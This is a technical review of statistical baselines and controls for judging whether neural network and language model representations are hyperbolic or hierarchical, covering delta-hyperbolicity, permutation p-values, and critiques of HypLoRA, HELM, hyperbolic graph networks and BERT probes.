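If activations do not differ from the baseline, they may have no structure, or the test may be too weak to detect it. Running the same test on artificial data with a known geometry (a positive control) helps distinguish these explanations.

A tree baseline can use the leaves of a balanced binary tree, with each edge given its own perpendicular direction. The Euclidean distance between two leaves then depends only on how far up the tree their branches meet, so δ is exactly zero (own derivation). A tree with 256 leaves has 510 edges, so it fits into 768 dimensions. A sphere baseline can use points on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, rotated randomly into the full space. Both sets then need added noise so that their total variance and effective dimension resemble those of the activations.

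The table uses a sphere to show how quickly noise hides a shape. It gives the δ_rel of a square on the sphere's equator after adding noise in many dimensions, ignoring random variation between points (own calculation).

| Length of noise vector / radius of sphere | δ_rel from the sphere |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.09 |

In 768 dimensions, 1,000 points of pure noise have a δ_rel of about 0.17 (own estimate). At the highest noise level in the table, δ_rel could not reveal the sphere. The tree control can fail too. In the earlier example of a noisy tree in 4,096 dimensions, mean relative delta ranked the tree and pure noise in the wrong order.

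### Shuffled and geometric controls in neural recordings

In *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) compared data from rat hippocampus with both unstructured and geometric controls, which makes the study a good model. They computed the correlations between 88 neurons while a rat explored a box, then linked the pairs one at a time, from the most to the least correlated. At each step they counted holes, meaning loops of links (and their higher-dimensional equivalents) that no fully linked groups of neurons fill in. The count depends only on the order of the correlations, so applying an increasing function to them cannot change it, whereas applying one to the distances can greatly change δ.

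| Control | Construction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Permute the entries of the correlation matrix, 1,000 times | About ten times as many holes as the real data |
| Matched row sums | Keep each neuron's expected total correlation | Similar to shuffled |
| Geometric | Distances between random points in cubes of up to 88 dimensions | Real data within this range |
| Place-field model | Simulate each neuron from its preferred region of the box | Within the geometric range |
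| Scrambled place fields | Permute the pixels of each preferred region first | Fewer holes than shuffled, but too many higher-dimensional ones for the geometric range |

The scrambled model has no spatial geometry, but it also differs clearly from shuffled data because the rat's movements drive all the model's neurons. Comparing against shuffled data alone would therefore have shown that there was structure, but not whether it was geometric.

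Shuffling a matrix of distances between activations is an equally weak control for δ. In Gaussian noise, differences in vector length cancel out of δ, but shuffling the distances breaks this cancellation. The mean δ of pure noise is therefore 29% lower than that of its shuffled distances (own calculation), so this control would make noise appear more tree-like than chance.

Giusti and colleagues also added noise to matrices with known geometry. A small amount shifted the curves of hole counts slightly, and a large amount made them indistinguishable from random ones. Their real data matched the geometric controls in eight of nine recordings during exploration, all five during wheel running and three of four during REM sleep. A match means only that the counts stayed below roughly the 97th percentile of the geometric controls, so it does not prove a geometry. These controls also all came from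 flat space. *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience* later applied the method to the question of curvature.

### Calculating significance

A baseline needs many random data sets, because a single one does not show how much the statistic varies by chance. If b of B random data sets have a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, the Monte Carlo p-value is

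p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the real data came from the null model, their statistic would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. Using b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1) makes p too small. Applying a formula that Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* gives a false positive rate of 9.5% for a test at the 5% level with B = 20. They also describe a case with 30,000 genes, no real effects and 1,000 permutations per gene, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which (b + 1)/(B + 1) is exact, and shows that it amounts to counting the original data as one of the permutations.

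Suppose 12 of 999 matched data sets in the invented example above score 0.10 or less. Then p is 13/1,000, or 0.013, and a researcher who had not chosen the direction beforehand should double it. The result is approximate because the covariance is an estimate. A test against isotropic noise could give an equally small p-value in the opposite direction, so significance does not help researchers choose a baseline.

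With B random baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). One untrained network therefore cannot give a value below 0.5, and 19 random data sets are the fewest that can reach 0.05. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026) uses 19 in one of its checks. It also tests whether its randomisation ran long enough. About two attempted changes per spike were sufficient, but a fixed total of 100,000 attempted changes left two data sets incompletely randomised.

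Tokens from one prompt are not independent observations, because they share a topic and influence one another's activations. A prompt gives only one independent value of δ, however many quartets it contains. The same problem affects statistics computed per token. If tokens in the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 prompts of 100 tokens contain as much information about an average as 920 independent tokens, not 10,000 (own calculation). The simplest solution is to compute one value per prompt and treat prompts as the units of analysis.

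Ideally, the random points should depend on each other much as the real activations do, since neighbouring tokens often have similar activations. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares ways to randomise a signal over time. Phase scrambling keeps the signal's spectrum, which describes how similarity fades along the sequence, while random shuffling destroys it. Shuffling the tokens would not change δ, because δ ignores order. Phase scrambling creates new points, and it keeps the covariance if it shifts all coordinates by the same random phases.

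Testing many layers also produces false positives. A model with an embedding layer and 32 further layers gives 33 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by chance 82% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower. Dividing the threshold by 33 controls the error but requires at least 659 random data sets per layer. Ten such models and four collections of prompts would require 26,399 per layer (own calculations). An alternative that needs fewer random data sets is to find the largest deviation from baseline across all layers, and compare it with the largest deviation in each random data set. Each random data set should cover all layers at once, as an untrained network does, to preserve the similarity between layers.

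### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

The choice of baseline was central to a dispute about whether language models represent concept hierarchies as perpendicular directions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one such vector for each vocabulary item and uses the vector's dot product with the final activation to calculate the item's probability. They reasoned that adding an "animal" vector to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. From this they proved that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors must be perpendicular to the animal vector.

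Coenen and colleagues' exact embedding of a tree in flat space also uses perpendicular steps, but in their embedding the steps to two siblings are also perpendicular to each other, which the theorem does not require. Park and colleagues report no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models.

They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, using 593 noun concepts from WordNet. They first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The cosine between the parent vector and the step to the child was close to zero after whitening but not before.

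*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, found similar patterns for random concepts. They ran the original study's code on nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and on emotions, where words for joy appeared perpendicular to sadness rather than opposite. Random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same pictures. Nonsense categories also formed polytopes, shapes with one corner per category, which the original study had used to represent sets of categories.

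Golechha and colleagues attribute the patterns to whitening and high dimension. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem would hold for any invented hierarchy. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 0.02.

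This argument explains why unrelated concepts look perpendicular, but not why the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. If parent and child were unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the step would be −0.71, not 0 (own calculation). Overlap explains this better, because every mammal word is also an animal word. If a parent vector is the average of 200 random perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the child is the average of 50 of them, the step between them is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. A reader made a related objection under the critique, asking why anyone would expect the plots to look different when the axes come from overlapping sets of words.

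In reply, Park pointed to new baselines in a revised version of the paper. Replacing the parent with a random concept moved the cosine far from zero, which rules out high dimension as the whole explanation. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words kept the cosine near zero, which confirmed that overlap matters. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones (the paper mentions −0.2). Reduced overlap alone would give a cosine of −0.21 if the child has 40% of the parent's words (own calculation).

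The 70% test shows that words of the same concept share a direction, so their average hardly depends on which words are sampled. It is weaker evidence for the hierarchy itself. If a parent's words are divided among its children, the parent's average vector is a weighted average of its children's average vectors. The dot products of the parent with the steps to its children must then average zero under the same weights (own derivation), so only a small scatter around zero is informative.

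Comparing sibling concepts gives stronger evidence, because siblings such as mammals and birds share few words. Their vectors were similar in the real model but not after shuffling. In another test, moving from plant to animal changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the mammal and reptile changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the log-odds for individual word pairs did change.

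Golechha and colleagues showed that the original plots and polytopes are not evidence of a learned hierarchy. Park and colleagues showed that the model's vectors do reflect WordNet's categories beyond what high dimension and overlap produce. Neither group tested why the vectors reflect those categories.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that hierarchical geometry arises because words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They prove that if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the tree, the main directions of variance separate broad branches first and finer ones later. Vectors from word2vec, which learns them from such co-occurrences, and Gemma's unembedding vectors both showed this pattern across many small trees and matched the prediction better than shuffled labels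 did. A model built only from the average co-occurrence at each tree distance also reproduced the nearly perpendicular steps, while random parents did not.

Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce this geometry, so the perpendicular steps are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart also conclude that usefulness does not drive the organisation, but their evidence cannot establish this. Their theory covers word2vec but not language model training.

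Their fitted model also shows that a complete hierarchy can be almost undetectable with δ. In their tree of organisms, words one, two, three and four links apart have distances of 1.67, 1.90, 1.96 and 1.98 (own calculation). Words more than one link apart are almost equidistant, as points are in high-dimensional noise.

The dispute concerns only the model's output end. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and proposes a different method for intermediate layers.

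## Whether better performance shows that representations are hyperbolic

The usual argument for hyperbolic networks starts with a low δ in an ordinary network's activations. Researchers add a hyperbolic layer, accuracy improves, and they take this as confirmation that the representations are hyperbolic. Khrulkov and colleagues concluded from the low δ_rel of image features that visual tasks can benefit from hyperbolic representations. Patil and colleagues present hyperbolic fine-tuning as a way to use hierarchical structure that token embeddings already have. He and colleagues credit HELM's higher benchmark scores to a more suitable geometry, which comes close to treating better performance as confirmation that the representations are hyperbolic.

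Better performance is evidence that representations are hyperbolic only if it would be less likely without hyperbolic structure. But a hyperbolic layer changes more than the curvature, and some of the other changes could raise accuracy on their own. Also, δ describes the original model's activations, whereas the accuracy comes from a different model, which was trained further or, in HELM's case, from scratch.

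### What a hyperbolic layer changes besides curvature

HypLoRA, a fine-tuning method by Menglin Yang and colleagues, is a hyperbolic version of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds the vector BAx to a layer's output, where x is an activation and A and B are trainable matrices. A simple hyperbolic adapter on the hyperboloid of curvature −1 works as follows.

1. The exponential map turns an activation of length ℓ into a point whose spatial coordinates (all except x₀) have length sinh ℓ and the same direction as the activation.
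2. BA multiplies the spatial coordinates, and x₀ is adjusted so that the point stays on the hyperboloid.
3. The logarithmic map returns the point to flat space, turning a spatial length s into arsinh s.

The hyperbolic update points in the same direction as LoRA's update, BAx, and differs only in length. If x has length ℓ and BA multiplies that length by g, LoRA's update has length gℓ and the hyperbolic update has length arsinh(g sinh ℓ). The table uses g = 0.1 (own derivation).

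| Length of activation | LoRA update | Hyperbolic update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 5.4 |

The hyperbolic adapter is therefore nonlinear and gives long activations disproportionately large updates. A flat adapter that rescaled BAx by the same function of length would make identical predictions, so accuracy cannot show which description is right. Menglin Yang and colleagues say that HypLoRA implicitly introduces "high-order interactions". They also note that some earlier hyperbolic layers apply a logarithmic map, then their matrix, then an exponential map. In an adapter, these maps cancel the adapter's own maps at either end, which leaves approximately the ordinary update BAx.

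Limits on vector length can also affect accuracy. In the Poincaré ball of curvature −1, the exponential map at the centre moves a vector of length ℓ to a Euclidean distance of tanh ℓ from the centre. If the software caps this distance at 1 − 10⁻⁵, all vectors longer than 6.1 end up at the same distance (own calculation). Losing the differences in length between these vectors could help a classifier if those differences are mostly noise. A Euclidean network needs the same limit for a fair comparison.

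A hyperbolic model may also outperform a baseline for more familiar reasons, such as having more parameters or being tuned more carefully. *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (Welz, Flek and Karimi, 2025) criticises earlier studies for not separating the effect of geometry from that of additional trainable parameters. Tuning may be unequal because a hyperbolic model has an additional setting, its curvature, and because researchers may spend more effort on their own model than on the baseline.

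### Fine-tuning with HypLoRA

Menglin Yang and colleagues tested HypLoRA on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning with several language models and report that it substantially improves performance. An online summary of the paper gives an average gain of 7.5% over ordinary LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA is a good control for the training data and, if the matrices have the same rank, for the number of parameters, but it does not control for HypLoRA's nonlinearity.

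The group reported that an earlier version of the method improved on LoRA by up to 17.3% on the hard AQuA problems. There are only 52 such problems, so if the figure is in percentage points, the gain is nine problems (own calculation). It is also the largest of several gains, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

### HELM's benchmark scores

He and colleagues trained HELM and its Euclidean controls from scratch on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, with the same tokeniser and similar numbers of parameters. The controls use the architectures of LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge and science.

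| Size and type | Euclidean model | HELM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 million parameters, dense | 23.3% | 24.0% | 0.7 |
| 120 million, with experts | 22.8% | 24.2% | 1.4 |
| 1 billion, with experts | 23.9% | 24.9% | 1.0 |

Random guessing would score about 24.0%, because one benchmark has five options per question and the others have four (own calculation). All three Euclidean models score below this, and the best HELM model scores less than a point above it. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning, although He and colleagues interpret them as a sign of better reasoning.

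The largest gain on any benchmark, which the paper advertises as "up to 4%", is 27.4% against 23.4% on OpenbookQA. That benchmark has 500 test questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points (own calculation), and chance could easily produce a gain of this size. The 1-billion-parameter models differ by 2.3 points on MMLU, which has many more questions, but even models with no relevant knowledge can score differently if they tend to choose different answer letters and the correct answers are spread unevenly over the letters. The tables give one score per model and no measure of variation between training runs.

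He and colleagues also trained a 120-million-parameter version in which all experts have curvature −1. Its average score was 23.7%, between those of the Euclidean model and the version with varied curvatures. They state that it beat the Euclidean model on all five benchmarks, but their table shows that it scored lower on MMLU, with 23.5% against 24.2%.

Even a larger gain would be hard to attribute to curvature. HELM's attention, for example, compares tokens by squared hyperbolic distance, while the Euclidean models use dot products. Up to a constant, the hyperbolic score is twice the dot product minus a term that grows with the lengths of both vectors (own derivation). A Euclidean model that compared tokens by squared Euclidean distance would be a closer control.

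### Setting curvature from delta

The rule of Khrulkov and colleagues for choosing the curvature −c of a hyperbolic layer, mentioned earlier, is

c = (0.144 / δ_rel)².

A lower δ_rel gives a more strongly curved space. Correcting the constant to 0.057 would not remove the rule's dependence on dimension. The table shows the original rule applied to Gaussian noise, using the earlier estimates of δ_rel for 1,000 points (own calculation).

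| Effective dimension of the noise | δ_rel | c |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 3.2 |

The recommended c rises by a factor of more than 30 across these data sets, although none of them contains a hierarchy. A network whose features vary in more directions would therefore get a more curved layer, even if its features were no more tree-like.

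The rule also gives the same c regardless of the scale of the features, because multiplying them all by a constant leaves δ_rel unchanged. But the exponential map depends on √c times the length of a vector, so if all features are multiplied by ten, c has to fall by a factor of 100 to give the same arrangement of points (own derivation). If the layer before the exponential map is trainable, the network can rescale its vectors and partly compensate for a poor choice of c.

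Welz and colleagues used the rule to set the initial curvature of a layer in T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and got the best or nearly the best accuracy on four data sets. However, the rule's values for the main task were all between 0.26 and 0.44, and settings of 0.1 and 1 were also competitive. The result supports a moderate curvature, but it is weak evidence that δ_rel finds the right curvature for each data set. At c = 10, accuracy fell to 2.2% on one data set and 0.2% on another. Clipping could be responsible, since the limit described above would put all vectors longer than 1.9 at the same distance from the centre (own calculation).

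### One layer with equal parameters

The main experiment by Welz and colleagues is better controlled than the HELM comparison. They froze T5 and added either a hyperbolic or a Euclidean layer between its encoder and decoder. The two layers had the same number of trainable parameters. In the main task, the model receives an entity and two relations, such as a song, "composer" and "country of citizenship", and must fill in the missing entities from a knowledge graph it has learned. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the test sets. The second column was calculated for this report.

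| Data set | Links per entity in the graph | Euclidean layer | Hyperbolic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.98 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| MLPQ | 1.04 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| PQ | 1.15 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| MetaQA | 1.88 | 19.8 | 25.4 |

In a second task, the model only had to extract the entity and relations from a question. The hyperbolic layer made little difference there. Its effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.9, though scores on three of the data sets were already above 95%.

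Welz and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic layers help most when the data are more hierarchical, which they judge by how many outgoing relations each entity has. But a tree has fewer links than nodes, and MetaQA has almost twice as many links as entities, so its graph must contain many loops unless most of the extra links join pairs that are already linked. 2WikiMultiHopQA had the smallest gain, although it is the only graph with few enough links to be a tree or a set of separate trees. The gains on PQ and MetaQA are large enough to take seriously, but across the datasets the gains do not increase as the graphs become more tree-like. The layer's nonlinearity could also explain the gains, because the layer becomes linear as c approaches zero.

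### When the task matches the geometry

A hyperbolic model may not do better just because its input is tree-like. Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, tested this with graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. They propose that a hyperbolic model helps only when the task also depends on distances in the graph.

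They first trained networks to predict the distance between pairs of nodes in a tree of 781 nodes and a square grid of 784. On the tree, hyperbolic networks had much lower errors when vectors had only a few dimensions, but by 128 dimensions the Euclidean networks were as accurate. On the grid, Euclidean networks were better at every dimension. One hyperbolic network could learn its own curvature, which ended up close to zero on the grid but not on the tree. The learned curvature is more direct evidence that the geometry matches the data than an accuracy score is.

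They then shuffled the target distances among the pairs. The tree did not change, so its δ was still zero, but the hyperbolic advantage disappeared. A second task, predicting each node's distance from a fixed node, gave a similar result. With three-dimensional vectors, the average error on a tree was 0.17 for the best hyperbolic network and 0.51 for the best Euclidean one. With shuffled targets, all the networks had errors of about 1.2.

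Naddeo and colleagues also compared models on five real networks, giving each model the same tuning budget. Link prediction asks whether two nodes are connected, and node classification asks which category a node belongs to. The table shows the best score of each kind on a 100-point scale. Here δ is measured in hops and not divided by the diameter.

| Network | δ | Links: Euclidean | Links: hyperbolic | Links: no graph | Classes: Euclidean | Classes: hyperbolic |
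|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Airport | 2 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Cora | 4 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.3 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Citeseer | 6.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 65.2 | 63.3 |

In link prediction, hyperbolic models had their largest advantage on the two most tree-like networks. In node classification, they did worse on four of the five networks. They led by one point on the fifth, Disease, but that is less than the standard deviation of three to five points across data splits. Naddeo and colleagues explain that classification rewards separating the categories, which doesn't require preserving distances in the graph. None of the classifiers' vectors preserved those distances well.

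The "no graph" column shows an ordinary network that sees only each node's features. On Disease, this network predicted links slightly better than the hyperbolic models, so the hyperbolic models' lead over Euclidean graph networks does not by itself show that they benefited from the tree. Naddeo and colleagues therefore added noise to make the features less informative. As they did, the graph networks overtook the ordinary network, and the hyperbolic ones kept higher scores and preserved distances better than the Euclidean ones. This is stronger evidence for a benefit from geometry than the original scores.

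These results weaken inferences about geometry from either a performance gain or the lack of one. The Disease graph is exactly a tree, but hyperbolic models gained almost nothing when classifying its nodes, so the lack of a gain does not rule out tree structure. A gain may reflect which distances improve the task score rather than the geometry of an existing model's activations.

### Hyperbolic probes of BERT

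A probe seems to avoid part of this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* compares how well Euclidean and Poincaré probes recover parse trees. Besides the usual linear map, the Poincaré probe has a second matrix, which the paper describes as theoretically redundant. The table shows the percentage of parse-tree links that each probe recovered.

| Input | Euclidean probe | Poincaré probe |
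|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context (ELMo, layer 0) | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The Poincaré probe did better than the Euclidean probe on BERT but not on vectors without context, so it is not simply better at fitting any input. Its advantage was greatest for long sentences. It scored best at a curvature of about −1, and its scores approached those of the Euclidean probe as the curvature approached zero. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the two probes differ in little besides the distance formula.

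The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of representing trees in Euclidean space. But this difficulty applies to ordinary distances, and both probes use squared distances. Coenen and colleagues showed by construction that squared Euclidean distances can reproduce a tree exactly. A 64-dimensional space has enough perpendicular directions for any sentence of up to 65 words, although a single linear map has to work for all sentences (own derivation). The better fit must therefore have another cause, such as the way the hyperbolic formula stretches long distances.

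The same paper tests sentiment, using sentences labelled only as positive or negative. The Poincaré probe again scored higher, at 84.9% versus 81.7% on layer 9 of BERT-base and 84.2% versus 83.5% on layer 10. Two opposite categories do not need a branching tree, so hierarchy does not easily explain this gain.

A trained probe can also create the structure it is meant to detect. The output of a Poincaré probe lies in hyperbolic space by design. To show this danger, the paper adds a GRU, a small network that combines information across the words of a sentence. For the ELMo vectors without context, the share of recovered links rose from 20.1% to 68.4% with the Euclidean probe and from 19.3% to 74.1% with the Poincaré probe. (These probes learned distance and depth together, so their starting scores differ from those in the table.) The GRU had learned to build parse trees that the vectors did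 not contain.

The Poincaré probe leads by 5.7 points in this test, more than it does on BERT in the table. Hyperbolic distance can thus be a better target for parse trees even when the input has no syntactic geometry. However, the two probes were almost equal on ELMo's first contextual layer once they had a GRU. The paper cautions that its results do not establish that BERT's syntactic subspaces are hyperbolic. The same caution applies to the hyperbolic probe in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*.

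### A fair comparison

The hyperbolic and Euclidean models should have the same architecture, number of parameters, limits on vector length and amount of tuning. Naddeo and colleagues did this for one of their hyperbolic networks by building a Euclidean version that differed only in the space containing its vectors. They also recomputed all the baseline scores instead of copying them from earlier papers, and corrected errors in how earlier work split or used the Disease and Airport data.

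Varying the curvature of a single layer does not show whether curvature or nonlinearity improves accuracy, because the layer becomes linear as its curvature approaches zero. A layer with positive curvature would help to separate the two. In the simple adapter above, replacing sinh and arsinh with sin and arcsin gives a spherical version, which is about equally nonlinear for short vectors (own derivation). If the spherical layer improved accuracy as much as the hyperbolic one, negative curvature could not be the reason for the improvement. A flat layer with a trainable function of vector length would test whether a suitable nonlinearity can produce the same improvement without curvature.

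Detecting small gains also takes many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true difference of one point with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per model. With a standard deviation of four points, as in node classification on Disease, it takes about 250 runs per model (own calculations, for independent runs and a test at the 5% level). Training both models on the same data splits and comparing them split by split can reduce the number of runs needed.

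The tasks should include some with a known hierarchy, some without one, and some with a hierarchy that is irrelevant to the answer. For a language model, researchers could train an adapter to predict distances in a taxonomy of nouns, then repeat this with the nouns randomly reassigned to positions in the taxonomy. If hyperbolic geometry still performed better after the reassignment, that advantage could not come from a match between the model's activations and the real taxonomy.
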